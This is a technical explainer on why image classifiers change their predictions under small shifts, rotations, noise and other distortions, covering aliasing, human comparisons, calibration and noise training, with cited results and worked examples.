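A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and records the filter's response at every position. The weights are the same everywhere, so moving the picture by one pixel moves the whole map of responses by one pixel (edges aside). This property is called shift-equivariance. If the network then averages each map over all positions, the averages don't change, which is called shift-invariance. Azulay and Weiss (2018) prove in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that a network built only from such steps gives the same answer wherever a pattern appears, even if the pattern was not in the training data.

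Real networks also subsample, to save computation. Max-pooling with a stride of 2 takes the values in pairs and keeps the larger of each pair. A strided convolution computes the filter's response only at every second position. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a one-dimensional example of the result. Here the signal moves one place to the left, and the value that drops off re-enters on the right:

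```
            signal             after max-pooling
original    0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1    0 1 0 1
shifted     0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0    1 1 1 1
```

The shift doubles the average of the output, from 0.5 to 1. Max-pooling is equivalent to two steps. The first takes the larger value of every overlapping pair, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 for the original signal. Shifting the signal shifts this result by the same amount. The change in the average comes from the second step, which keeps every other value and gives either 0 1 0 1 or 1 1 1 1, depending on where the signal starts.

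Under the sampling theorem, the second step is safe only if it leaves at least two samples per cycle of the fastest wave in the signal. Since the step removes every second value, the shortest permissible wave is four places long. But 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 has an average of 0.75 and contains a wave only two places long, which alternates between −0.25 and +0.25. One set of positions includes only the −0.25 and averages 0.5, while the other includes only the +0.25 and averages 1. The fast wave has become a false change in the average through aliasing, the effect that also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards.

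Repeated subsampling makes this worse. If a network halves the resolution of its feature maps five times, the final maps are guaranteed to shift exactly with the image only when the image moves by a multiple of 32 pixels in both directions, which is true of one shift in 1,024. In a small CIFAR-10 network, Zhang found that the maps moved with the image for every shift until the first subsampling step. After that, they did so only for shifts by an even number of pixels, and the required multiple doubled with each further step.

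### How often one pixel changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. In one test they cut a random square from the picture, resized it to the network's input size, and compared the answer with the one for a square one pixel further along the diagonal. In another they shrank the whole picture to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel. The table shows how often the top answer changed:

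| Network | Shifted crop | Shrunken picture on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch version) | 6% | 18% |
| VGG16 (Keras version) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch version) | 6% | 20% |
| ResNet50 (Keras version) | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch version) | 7% | 19% |

These rates are for random shifts, not ones chosen to cause errors. They measure how often the prediction changes, including from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by less.

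Azulay and Weiss also trained simple classifiers on the networks' intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the predictions of classifiers trained on early layers less than 5% of the time. The rate rose with depth, as expected if subsampling causes the sensitivity to shifts.

Standard training uses random crops, which give the networks shifted copies of their training pictures. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches invariance only for pictures that resemble the training set, and that photographers' habits limit the variety in that set. They marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all show the dog's face close up and in the centre. A network can fit such pictures without learning anything about small terriers in a corner.

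Two measurements support this. When the picture on the black background was about 220 pixels wide, close to the size used in training, a one-pixel change altered the prediction about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% at 100 pixels. With ordinary crops, the rate was near zero for pictures that closely resembled their ten nearest training pictures, but approached 30% for the least typical ones. Unusual pictures may also lie closer to a decision boundary, where any perturbation changes the prediction more easily. This probably explains part of the pattern, because Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence predicts how stable other networks are, though less well than similarity to the training set does.

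### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before discarding values. Zhang puts the blur between the two steps of max-pooling. In the example above, a blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ turns 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 into 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75. Keeping every second value then gives either 0.5 1 0.5 1 or 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75. The two outputs still differ, but both average 0.75.

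Zhang measured consistency, the share of cases in which two random shifts of a picture receive the same answer:

| Network | Shifted copies in training | Clean accuracy, without and with blur | Consistency, without and with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | yes | 76.2%, 77.0% | 89.2%, 91.3% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | no | 91.6%, 93.0% | 88.1%, 98.1% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | yes | 93.4%, 93.2% | 96.6%, 98.8% |

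On CIFAR-10, blurring alone gave higher consistency than training on shifted pictures alone. On ImageNet, blurring removed only about a fifth of the disagreements, though doubling the number of layers removed far fewer. Blurring also made predictions more stable under changes it wasn't designed to handle. On the slowly changing picture sequences of ImageNet-P, the flip rate fell from 6.8% to 5.7% under rotation and from 14.0% to 12.4% under Gaussian noise.

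When Zhang let training adjust the weights of a five-value blur on CIFAR-10, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% while accuracy held steady. The ordinary loss measures how well predictions match the correct labels, with no separate term for stability.

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the answer in about 15% of cases with small pictures on black. Their explanation is that the non-linear steps after the blur create new fast waves. They take a signal with a single 1 in it, blur it with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, and keep every second value. The result is 0 4 4 0 for one position of the 1 and 1 6 1 0 for the next. Both add up to 8. A typical next step subtracts a constant, say 5, and sets negative results to zero, after which the totals are 0 and 1. (Their table gives 6 for the second total because it leaves out the subtraction,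 but the conclusion is the same.)

The most reliable way to keep a small shift from changing the prediction is to avoid subsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. It was perfectly shift-invariant and had about the same accuracy as a similar network that subsampled, about 80%. On larger images, this approach takes too much computation to be practical, up to 256 times as much in the deepest layers according to Zhang.

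The method in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) still subsamples, but it computes both possible sets of values and keeps the one with more energy. In the pooling example, that set is 1 1 1 1 whether or not the signal has moved. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) anchors the sampling to a reference point that moves with the content, and reports 100% consistency on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both guarantees apply to circular shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other.

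### Realistic shifts and newer networks

When a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the frame and a new one enters. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel picture. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures whose main object stays visible in every crop. Their networks included DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on a very large unlabelled collection, and AFC, a convolutional network that removes aliasing from its non-linear steps as well. The last three columns give the share of pictures for which the output stayed the same after a one-pixel shift:

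| Network | Accuracy | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Nearest neighbour, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 65.6% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 89.8% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 95.1% |

Shifman and Weiss report that a one-pixel shift significantly changes how the best models represent about 40% of pictures. This figure comes from the last column, which measures whether the network's internal features still pick out the same picture as the most similar among 1,300 of the same class. Several of those pictures may be almost equally similar, so a slight change in the features can change which one ranks first. DINOv2's label changed for only 2.4% of pictures under a random one-pixel shift and 6.5% under the worst one. When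 shifts of up to nine pixels were allowed, the worst shift changed its label for 16%.

The last row shows their remedy, which needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every 140-pixel crop of the picture, and the network receives only the highest-scoring crop. A shifted picture contains almost all the same crops, so the same one usually scores highest. There are 85 possible positions in each direction. If the highest-scoring crop is equally likely to be at any of them, the probability that it remains the highest-scoring crop under every one-pixel shift is at least (83/87)², or 91%. For nine-pixel shifts, this lower bound drops to 42%. The smaller crop reduces DINOv2's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

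### Why transformers have the same problem

A vision transformer splits an image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and converts each one into a list of numbers using the same weights. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, point out that this is a convolution with a stride of 16, so the first step subsamples heavily. A one-pixel shift moves a column of pixels from every patch into its neighbour. Many transformers also add a code for each patch's absolute position, so even a shift of exactly 16 pixels changes what the later layers receive.

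Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, to avoid aliasing. On ImageNet, the small version of XCiT kept the same prediction under 91.4% of random circular shifts, and the rebuilt version under 99.5%. They then tested all 169 circular shifts of up to six pixels each way, counting an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every shift. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for the original and from 81.8% to 81.3% for the rebuilt network. The rebuilt network also did best with realistic shifts, where the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply, while a plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy when the crop moved by whole pixels. Training the rebuilt network took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original on the same machine.

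The patch grid also affects the newest pretrained models, although the evidence comes from labeling every pixel of an image rather than classifying the whole image. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) tests DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 on this task. Averaging each model's results over four positions of the grid, without retraining, raised the standard overlap score on one dataset from 43.8 to 45.2 for DINOv2 and from 48.8 to 49.6 for DINOv3.

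### What rotation adds

Rotating a picture changes the values of the filter responses. A filter that subtracts the left-hand neighbour's value from each pixel measures how fast brightness rises from left to right. If brightness rises steadily in that direction across the picture, turning the picture by 30° lowers the response to 87% of its original value, and turning it by 90° lowers it to zero. Other filters may respond to the new direction, but nothing in an ordinary network links them to the first filter.

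Rotation also damages the picture, partly through interpolation. When a white line one pixel wide moves by half a pixel, interpolation turns it into two columns of mid-grey. Under rotation, each pixel moves by a different distance, so some areas stay sharp while others soften. Rotation also moves the corners out of the frame. A square picture rotated by an angle θ (up to 90°) keeps 2/(1 + sin θ + cos θ) of its area, which is 93% at 10° and 85% at 30°.

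Lost corners are not the main cause of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues placed their pictures on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained networks on these padded pictures. For a standard ImageNet network, worst-case accuracy under rotation was 23.8% with the padding and 45.0% without it. The fill in the empty corners does affect accuracy, which dropped significantly when they trained with black borders and tested with mirrored ones, or the reverse.

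Quarter-turns test the effect of rotation without this damage, because they only rearrange the pixels, with no interpolation or lost corners. *GC-LIF* (2026) reports that ordinary convolutional networks trained on upright pictures lost between 19 and 59 percentage points of accuracy across five small-image datasets when the test included all four orientations. The largest losses were on handwritten characters, where some of the drop may be unavoidable because a half-turn can make a 6 look like a 9.

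### Building the symmetry into the network

A network can have rotation built in instead of learning it from rotated examples. A quarter-turn-equivariant network applies each filter in all four orientations. Rotating the image by 90° then rotates the response maps and moves each one to the next orientation's slot, without creating new values. Combining the four slots in a way that ignores their order makes the prediction invariant to quarter turns.

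Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, compared this design with data augmentation. They trained four versions of the convolutional network ConvNeXt from scratch on each of nine image datasets. Averaged over the datasets' own validation pictures, the accuracies were:

| Version | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 57.3% |
| Ordinary network, trained with random quarter-turns | 49.5% |
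| Equivariant network, invariant output | 62.5% |
| Equivariant network, output that keeps the four orientations separate | 67.5% |

The built-in symmetry raised accuracy where augmentation lowered it, using about a sixth of the parameters. But its advantage shrank by 9.7 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images. After pretraining on ImageNet, the ordinary network was more accurate, at 84.5% against 81.6% for the network with built-in symmetry.

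These scores measure general accuracy. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) compared networks on rotated images from a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Training an ordinary network on images rotated by up to 180° in either direction lowered its clean accuracy from 88.0% to 86.5%, and its accuracy still varied between 85.0% and 86.5% across the four quarter-turns. The equivariant version stayed between 88.4% and 88.6%.

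Exact equivariance to quarter-turns does not guarantee equivariance at 30°. Rotating an image by such an angle on a square pixel grid requires interpolation, so any design can be only approximately equivariant at these angles. Full invariance also discards information that can be useful. In the comparison by Hölzl and colleagues, the invariant output scored five points below the one that kept orientations separate. On SUN397, a set of photographed scenes, the invariant output scored 27.7%, compared with 35.8% for the ordinary network.

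## When do large perturbations cause misclassification?

A large perturbation can cause misclassification in four ways. It can move the image across a nearby decision boundary even though people still recognize the object, or produce an image unlike anything in the training set. It can also destroy the information needed to tell the categories apart, or change the correct label, as when rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. Better training helps when the boundary is too close or the image is unfamiliar, but no classifier can recover destroyed information.

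| Cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Nearby boundary | People still name the object, and the boundary distance measured on the clean picture predicts the error rate |
| Unfamiliar picture | People still name the object, the boundary distance predicts far fewer errors, and training on the perturbation removes many of them |
| Destroyed information | People and networks trained on the perturbation both do little better than guessing |
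| Changed answer | People who have not seen the original agree on a new answer |

These causes can overlap. Strong noise makes an image unlike the training images and also destroys information in it. Training on noisy images also moves the nearby decision boundaries. Telling the causes apart takes measurements, because how severe a perturbation looks poorly predicts how many errors it causes.

### The lowest possible error under noise

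Suppose a classifier receives a noisy copy x of one of two known pictures, A and B, and has to name the original. The two are equally likely and lie at an L2 distance of 4. They might, for example, differ only in 16 pixel values that are 0 in one picture and 1 in the other. For Gaussian noise, the odds that x came from A are

$$\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert x-B\rVert_2^2-\lVert x-A\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

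These odds favour whichever picture is nearer to x. Choosing the nearer one is therefore the best possible rule, since any other rule sometimes picks the less probable answer. Its boundary is flat and lies halfway between the pictures, at distance 2 from each, so the flip-probability formula gives its error rate as Φ(−2/σ):

| Noise strength σ | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
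| 2 | 16% |
| 4 | 31% |

No classifier, including a person, can do better than this limit. Clipping the noisy values can't lower it, because clipping only discards information. Reducing the contrast to 30% before adding the noise shrinks the distance between the pictures from 4 to 1.2, which raises the lowest possible error at σ = 0.5 from 0.003% to 11.5%. Reducing the contrast without adding noise does much less damage, because software can restore the original values, apart from rounding errors.

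Photographs of different objects usually lie much further apart. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. Ignoring clipping, Gaussian noise would need to reach σ = 4.1 before an observer who knew both versions confused them 1% of the time. That is about ten times the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Benchmark noise therefore leaves plenty of information to tell two such pictures apart, although a real classifier has a harder task because it must recognise a bird it has never seen.

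### People compared with early networks

Nobody can calculate the lowest possible error for real categories, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible image. Researchers instead show people the same distorted images they give the classifier. If people can name the object, the image must still contain enough information to identify it.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, used photographs of ten dog breeds. They recruited 15 people online, who first studied 25 examples of each breed and could look at them again while answering. The distortions were blur and Gaussian noise, with σ from 0.16 to 0.78 on the 0-to-1 scale. They used noise this strong because people were still accurate at σ = 0.39 in a pilot.

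People averaged 92.9% accuracy on clean validation images, about the same as the networks. On distorted images, people were much more accurate than the networks, and they were still more accurate than networks fine-tuned on the same type of distortion. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks lost it faster under noise. At high distortion, the networks without fine-tuning assigned nearly every image to one or two breeds, and their errors correlated only weakly with people's.

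The scoring rule may have exaggerated the gap. Each picture appeared first at its strongest distortion, and a correct answer at any level also counted for all milder levels. Someone guessing at random each time would score 10% at the strongest of five levels but 41% at the mildest, after five chances to guess correctly. A network that always gave the same breed would score 10% at every level.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by never showing anyone the same picture twice. The study collected 82,880 answers in a laboratory across 12 kinds of distortion, with three to six people per experiment. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 categories, such as "dog", "bottle" or "car". The mask limits further processing in the brain,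 which allows a fairer comparison with networks that process a picture in a single pass.

People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better under low contrast and much better under noise, blur and rotation by multiples of 90 degrees.

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of this work, gives accuracies for the noise experiment. The experiment used greyscale pictures with contrast reduced to 30% and added a random number between −w and w to each pixel, where w is the noise width. A width of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.058, which is equivalent to about 0.19 on a full-contrast picture.

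| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at width 0.1 | Width giving about 46% accuracy | Width giving about 17% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

VGG-16 was more accurate than people without noise, but noise less than a third as strong brought it down to 46%.

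The wrong answers suggest that nearby boundaries were not the only cause. At width 0.35, AlexNet labelled 92% of all pictures "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 labelled 63% "dog". People still spread their answers over the 16 categories. A network's most common label also depended on the distortion. ResNet-152 mostly answered "bottle" under strong uniform noise, but "dog" or "bird" when the distortion scrambled the positions of the waves that make up a picture.

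Flat boundaries can't explain why AlexNet answered "bottle" on 92% of the noisy pictures. It was right on 70% of the noise-free pictures, so it could have answered "bottle" on at most about 36% of them (the 30% it got wrong plus the 6% that showed bottles). Symmetric noise moves a picture across a flat boundary at most half the time, so it would turn at most half of the remaining 64% into "bottle", for a total of no more than about 68%. Strong noise must have moved these pictures into a region where the network's behaviour had little to do with its behaviour near clean pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks may process noise as part of an object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object.

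Training networks on distorted images confirmed that the images still contained much of the information needed to classify them. Geirhos and colleagues trained each network from scratch on one distortion, and it was far more accurate than people on that distortion, though not on a different kind of noise. The trained networks also spread their answers almost evenly across the classes, even at distortion levels where their accuracy was low.

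Dodge and Karam's fine-tuned networks never matched human performance, but they had only 250 training photographs. The later networks trained on about a fifth of ImageNet's million-plus photographs and had to distinguish 16 broad categories instead of ten dog breeds.

### Newer networks and stranger distortions

Training sets of billions of web pictures already include blur, noise and compression, so these corruptions are not new to networks trained on them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online. They tested 58 networks and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory after viewing each picture for 2.5 seconds. Averaged over all distortions and five strengths, the best network scored 67.5%, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. Random guessing among the 16 categories would score 6.25%.

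Li and colleagues also trained one large vision transformer on more than 336,000 pictures with these distortions, to find out how much usable information was left. The last column gives its accuracy at the strongest setting:

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network | After training, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small photographs | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 47.7% |
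| Bent vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 90.0% |
| Displaced strips and colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 93.4% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 92.5% |
| Covering with geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 73.7% |
| Covering with pieces of other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

This training raised the transformer's score on the strongest vertical lines from 19.4% to 90.0%, so most of its earlier errors came from unfamiliarity with the lines rather than lost information. On the strongest mosaics, its score rose from 14.7% to 47.7%, so some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable.

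With pieces of other photographs covering 92% of the object, it reached only 14.3%. Yet it still scored 73.7% when geometric shapes covered 93%. The amount of covering therefore can't be the whole explanation. Pieces of other photographs also add misleading content, which shapes do not. (The paper's averages for this transformer disagree with its results by strength on both kinds of covering, so these two figures are less certain than the others.)

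If a network can classify perturbed images correctly after training, the images must still contain useful information, but if it fails, the training may just have been inadequate. Human failure is even weaker evidence that the information is gone, because the best networks far outperformed people on covered pictures. Li and colleagues think the networks probably used whatever background was still visible, which would let them answer correctly even when almost nothing of the object remained.

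Milder covering reduces people's accuracy much less. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, a 2026 experiment with 165 people, recognition accuracy fell from 93.0% on the original pictures to between 85.5% and 87.4% on partly covered ones.

For older distortions, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, offer a scale based on human difficulty instead of settings such as blur width. They convert accuracy p to its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), and measure how far the average falls below that for undistorted pictures, in units of the undistorted pictures' standard deviation:

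$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}}-\bar l_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

If people's log-odds on undistorted pictures averaged 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a distortion that lowered the average to 1.4 would score −3, because the drop is three standard deviations. In existing data with four people per condition, people did better than chance in 54 of 65 conditions. The other 11 formed a separate group at the extreme end of the scale. The pictures in those 11 conditions may contain little or no recognisable information, which would make them a poor test of whether networks see as people do.

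Equal accuracy need not mean the same mistakes. Researchers compare mistakes with error consistency, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If two observers are each right on 80% of pictures and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pictures. If they actually match on 80%, their error consistency, κ, is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. On the LAION-C distortions, κ between networks and people was at most about 0.45. Xu and colleagues find that people's mistakes still resemble each other more than any network's mistakes resemble theirs. Averages across corruptions are more reliable for these comparisons, since *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) finds that scores for a single corruption can be very uncertain.

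### When the correct answer changes

Suppose a test turns half of its digits upside down but keeps their labels, and that an upside-down 6 looks exactly like a 9. No classifier can tell from the image which of the two the writer meant, so none can score above 50% on those digits. With ten equally common digits, overall accuracy can't exceed 90%. Many of the answers counted as errors would match what people see in the rotated images.

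The opposite mistake, keeping the old answer after the picture has changed, is harder to notice because a benchmark rewards it. Tramèr and colleagues define two kinds of failure:

- Excessive sensitivity: the classifier's answer changes, but the correct answer does not.
- Excessive invariance: the correct answer changes, but the classifier's answer does not.

The size of the smallest change to an image that changes its correct label is ε*. A classifier that learns to ignore only changes smaller than ε* may still change its answer after larger, harmless ones, but if it learns to ignore every change up to some larger size, it will also ignore at least one that changes the correct label.

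In the 5 by 5 picture of a white line, erasing the line is a smaller L2 change than moving it by one pixel. A classifier that gives the same label after any change up to the size of the one-pixel move must therefore also label a blank picture as a line.

A distance measure would resolve the conflict if it placed every picture closer to all pictures with the same correct label than to any picture with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying perfectly, because a program with that measure could classify any picture by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

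To test this on MNIST, they altered digits so that people would read them as different digits. For each original, their program found the closest example of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it within a fixed limit per pixel. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit. With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, 37% of the program's alterations and 88% of the hand-made ones succeeded.

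They then tested these pictures on a network that was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of MNIST test pictures under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network gave the original label for 96% of the digits altered by the program, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of those digits and on 12% of the ones altered by hand. The proof was sound, but the changes it covered included some that turn one digit into another.

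An undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the program's successful alterations at 0.4, compared with 16% for a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3. Across a series of adversarially trained networks, agreement fell as the maximum change used in training increased.

This flaw doesn't show up in ordinary MNIST accuracy because the dataset contains only centred, upright digits. A network can rely on a feature such as the number of bright pixels, which has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. That feature still helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even when pixels change by 0.4. Adding small rotations and shifts to the adversarial training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended network.

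The same conflict exists in photographs. Random noise with the same length as the change from a goldfinch to a pineapple has σ of about 0.05, which people can hardly see. A classifier that gives the same label after every change of that length must label the pineapple a goldfinch. Small objects make this problem worse, because replacing one changes only a few pixels.

### Does confidence fall along with accuracy?

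A classifier converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the highest of these is its confidence. If confidence fell as fast as accuracy, software could pass low-confidence images to a person. The usual measure of how closely confidence matches accuracy is the expected calibration error. It groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 100 answers all have 90% confidence and 70 are right, the error is 0.20.

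Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this on rotated and shifted digits, and on 16 corruptions at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the perturbations grew. They compared an ordinary network with two remedies. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant that makes confidence match accuracy on held-out clean pictures. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks, in this case ten. The table gives the calibration error for the median corrupted test set, and the level that the worst quarter exceeded:

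| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling uses the same constant for every image, so it can't adapt when corruption widens the gap. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five networks.

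A classifier's confidence can rise as an image deteriorates. In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, the networks' probabilities generally became more spread out across categories as distortion increased. Under some of the strongest uniform noise, however, the confidence of all three networks rose again, and they chose only a few categories.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the newer networks ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT are underconfident on clean ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 versus 0.038). As ImageNet-C corruptions became stronger, the older networks' calibration error rose and the newer ones' fell.

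This improvement in calibration is partly two errors cancelling out. Suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on clean pictures, and corruption lowers these to 65% and 63%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2 because accuracy fell faster than confidence. If the underconfidence on clean pictures is corrected first, the same corruption can leave the network overconfident. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean pictures from 0.094 to 0.016, but it increased EVA's by 0.018 at corruption severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5.

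Results on other kinds of images are less encouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite images and found that cloud and sensor noise severely degraded accuracy and calibration together. A network's accuracy rank on clean images barely predicted its rank under strong sensor noise.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks with real changes in the images, such as those caused by a different hospital scanner. Fine-tuning a large pretrained network gave better calibration than training from scratch, and ensembles improved it further. For single networks, including a few unrelated images when adjusting the confidence improved calibration most. But methods that improved calibration on changed images often worsened it on ordinary ones.

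Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, don't reliably decline to answer when the picture is unreadable. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred pictures in seven steps. On one test of whether an object is present, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, yet many answers stayed the same throughout. An unchanged answer isn't necessarily wrong, since 93.3% of them were correct even under the strongest blur. These may be answers to the easiest questions, or to ones that general knowledge can answer without the lost detail.

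*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked 25 open models to predict how blur would affect their accuracy. All but one predicted a drop, but 23 of them overestimated it. They often predicted zero accuracy, although their accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to the level of guessing.

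## What does training on noisy images change?

Training on noisy images makes a network much more accurate on images with the same kind of noise, largely because its scores depend less on fine detail in a few pixels. It usually lowers accuracy on clean images by between a fraction of a percentage point and several points, depending on how strong the noise is and how many training images receive it. A network trained this way on a small dataset can classify noisy versions of its training images almost perfectly and still misclassify more than a fifth of new images with the same noise.

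### The procedure

Noise training is a form of data augmentation that adds new random Gaussian noise to a training image each time it is used and keeps the label unchanged. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) explains intuitively that noise smears out each data point, which makes it hard for a network to fit individual points exactly.

Researchers differ in how they choose σ and how many images they leave clean. Ford and colleagues add noise to every image but draw σ uniformly between 0 and a maximum. With a maximum of 0.4, a tenth of the images get σ below 0.04 and look nearly clean. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) add noise to only half the images in each batch (*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*).

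### What the noise adds to the loss

For a linear model with a squared loss, the effect has an exact formula. The model multiplies the pixel values x by weights w and compares the sum with a target t. Adding noise ε to the pixels changes the loss to

$$(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)-t)^2=(w\cdot x-t)^2+2(w\cdot x-t)(w\cdot\varepsilon)+(w\cdot\varepsilon)^2$$

Averaged over many noise draws, the middle term is zero because positive and negative noise values are equally likely. The last term averages σ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the weights are 3 and 4 and σ = 0.1, the noise adds 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 on average. Without clipping, this holds for noise of any strength. Training on noisy inputs is therefore the same, on average, as training on clean inputs with a penalty on large weights, a method called ridge regression.

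The penalty favours information that many pixels share. Suppose a brightness signal with a standard deviation of 0.25 appears identically in n pixels, and a linear model has to recover it from their noisy values. The best weights return this share of the signal:

$$\frac{0.25^2\,n}{0.25^2\,n+\sigma^2}$$

If only one pixel carries the signal, the model returns 86% of it at σ = 0.1 but only 20% at σ = 0.5. If 100 pixels carry it, the model still returns 96% at σ = 0.5, because averaging over the pixels cancels most of the noise. A model trained on strong noise uses the same weights on clean images, so it responds weakly to fine detail there too, which is one reason noise training can lower clean accuracy.

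### From linear models to networks

For a smooth network and small σ, a Taylor expansion approximates the loss near each training image by its value, slope and curvature there. The slope term averages to zero, which leaves

$$\text{average loss}\ \approx\ L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L(x)$$

The trace is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each pixel value. For the linear model, each second derivative is 2wᵢ², so the formula again gives σ²‖w‖².

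Bishop, who credits Webb with deriving the added term earlier, worked out what it does to a network. With output y and loss ½(y − t)², the trace is

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2+(y-t)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2y}{\partial x_i^2}$$

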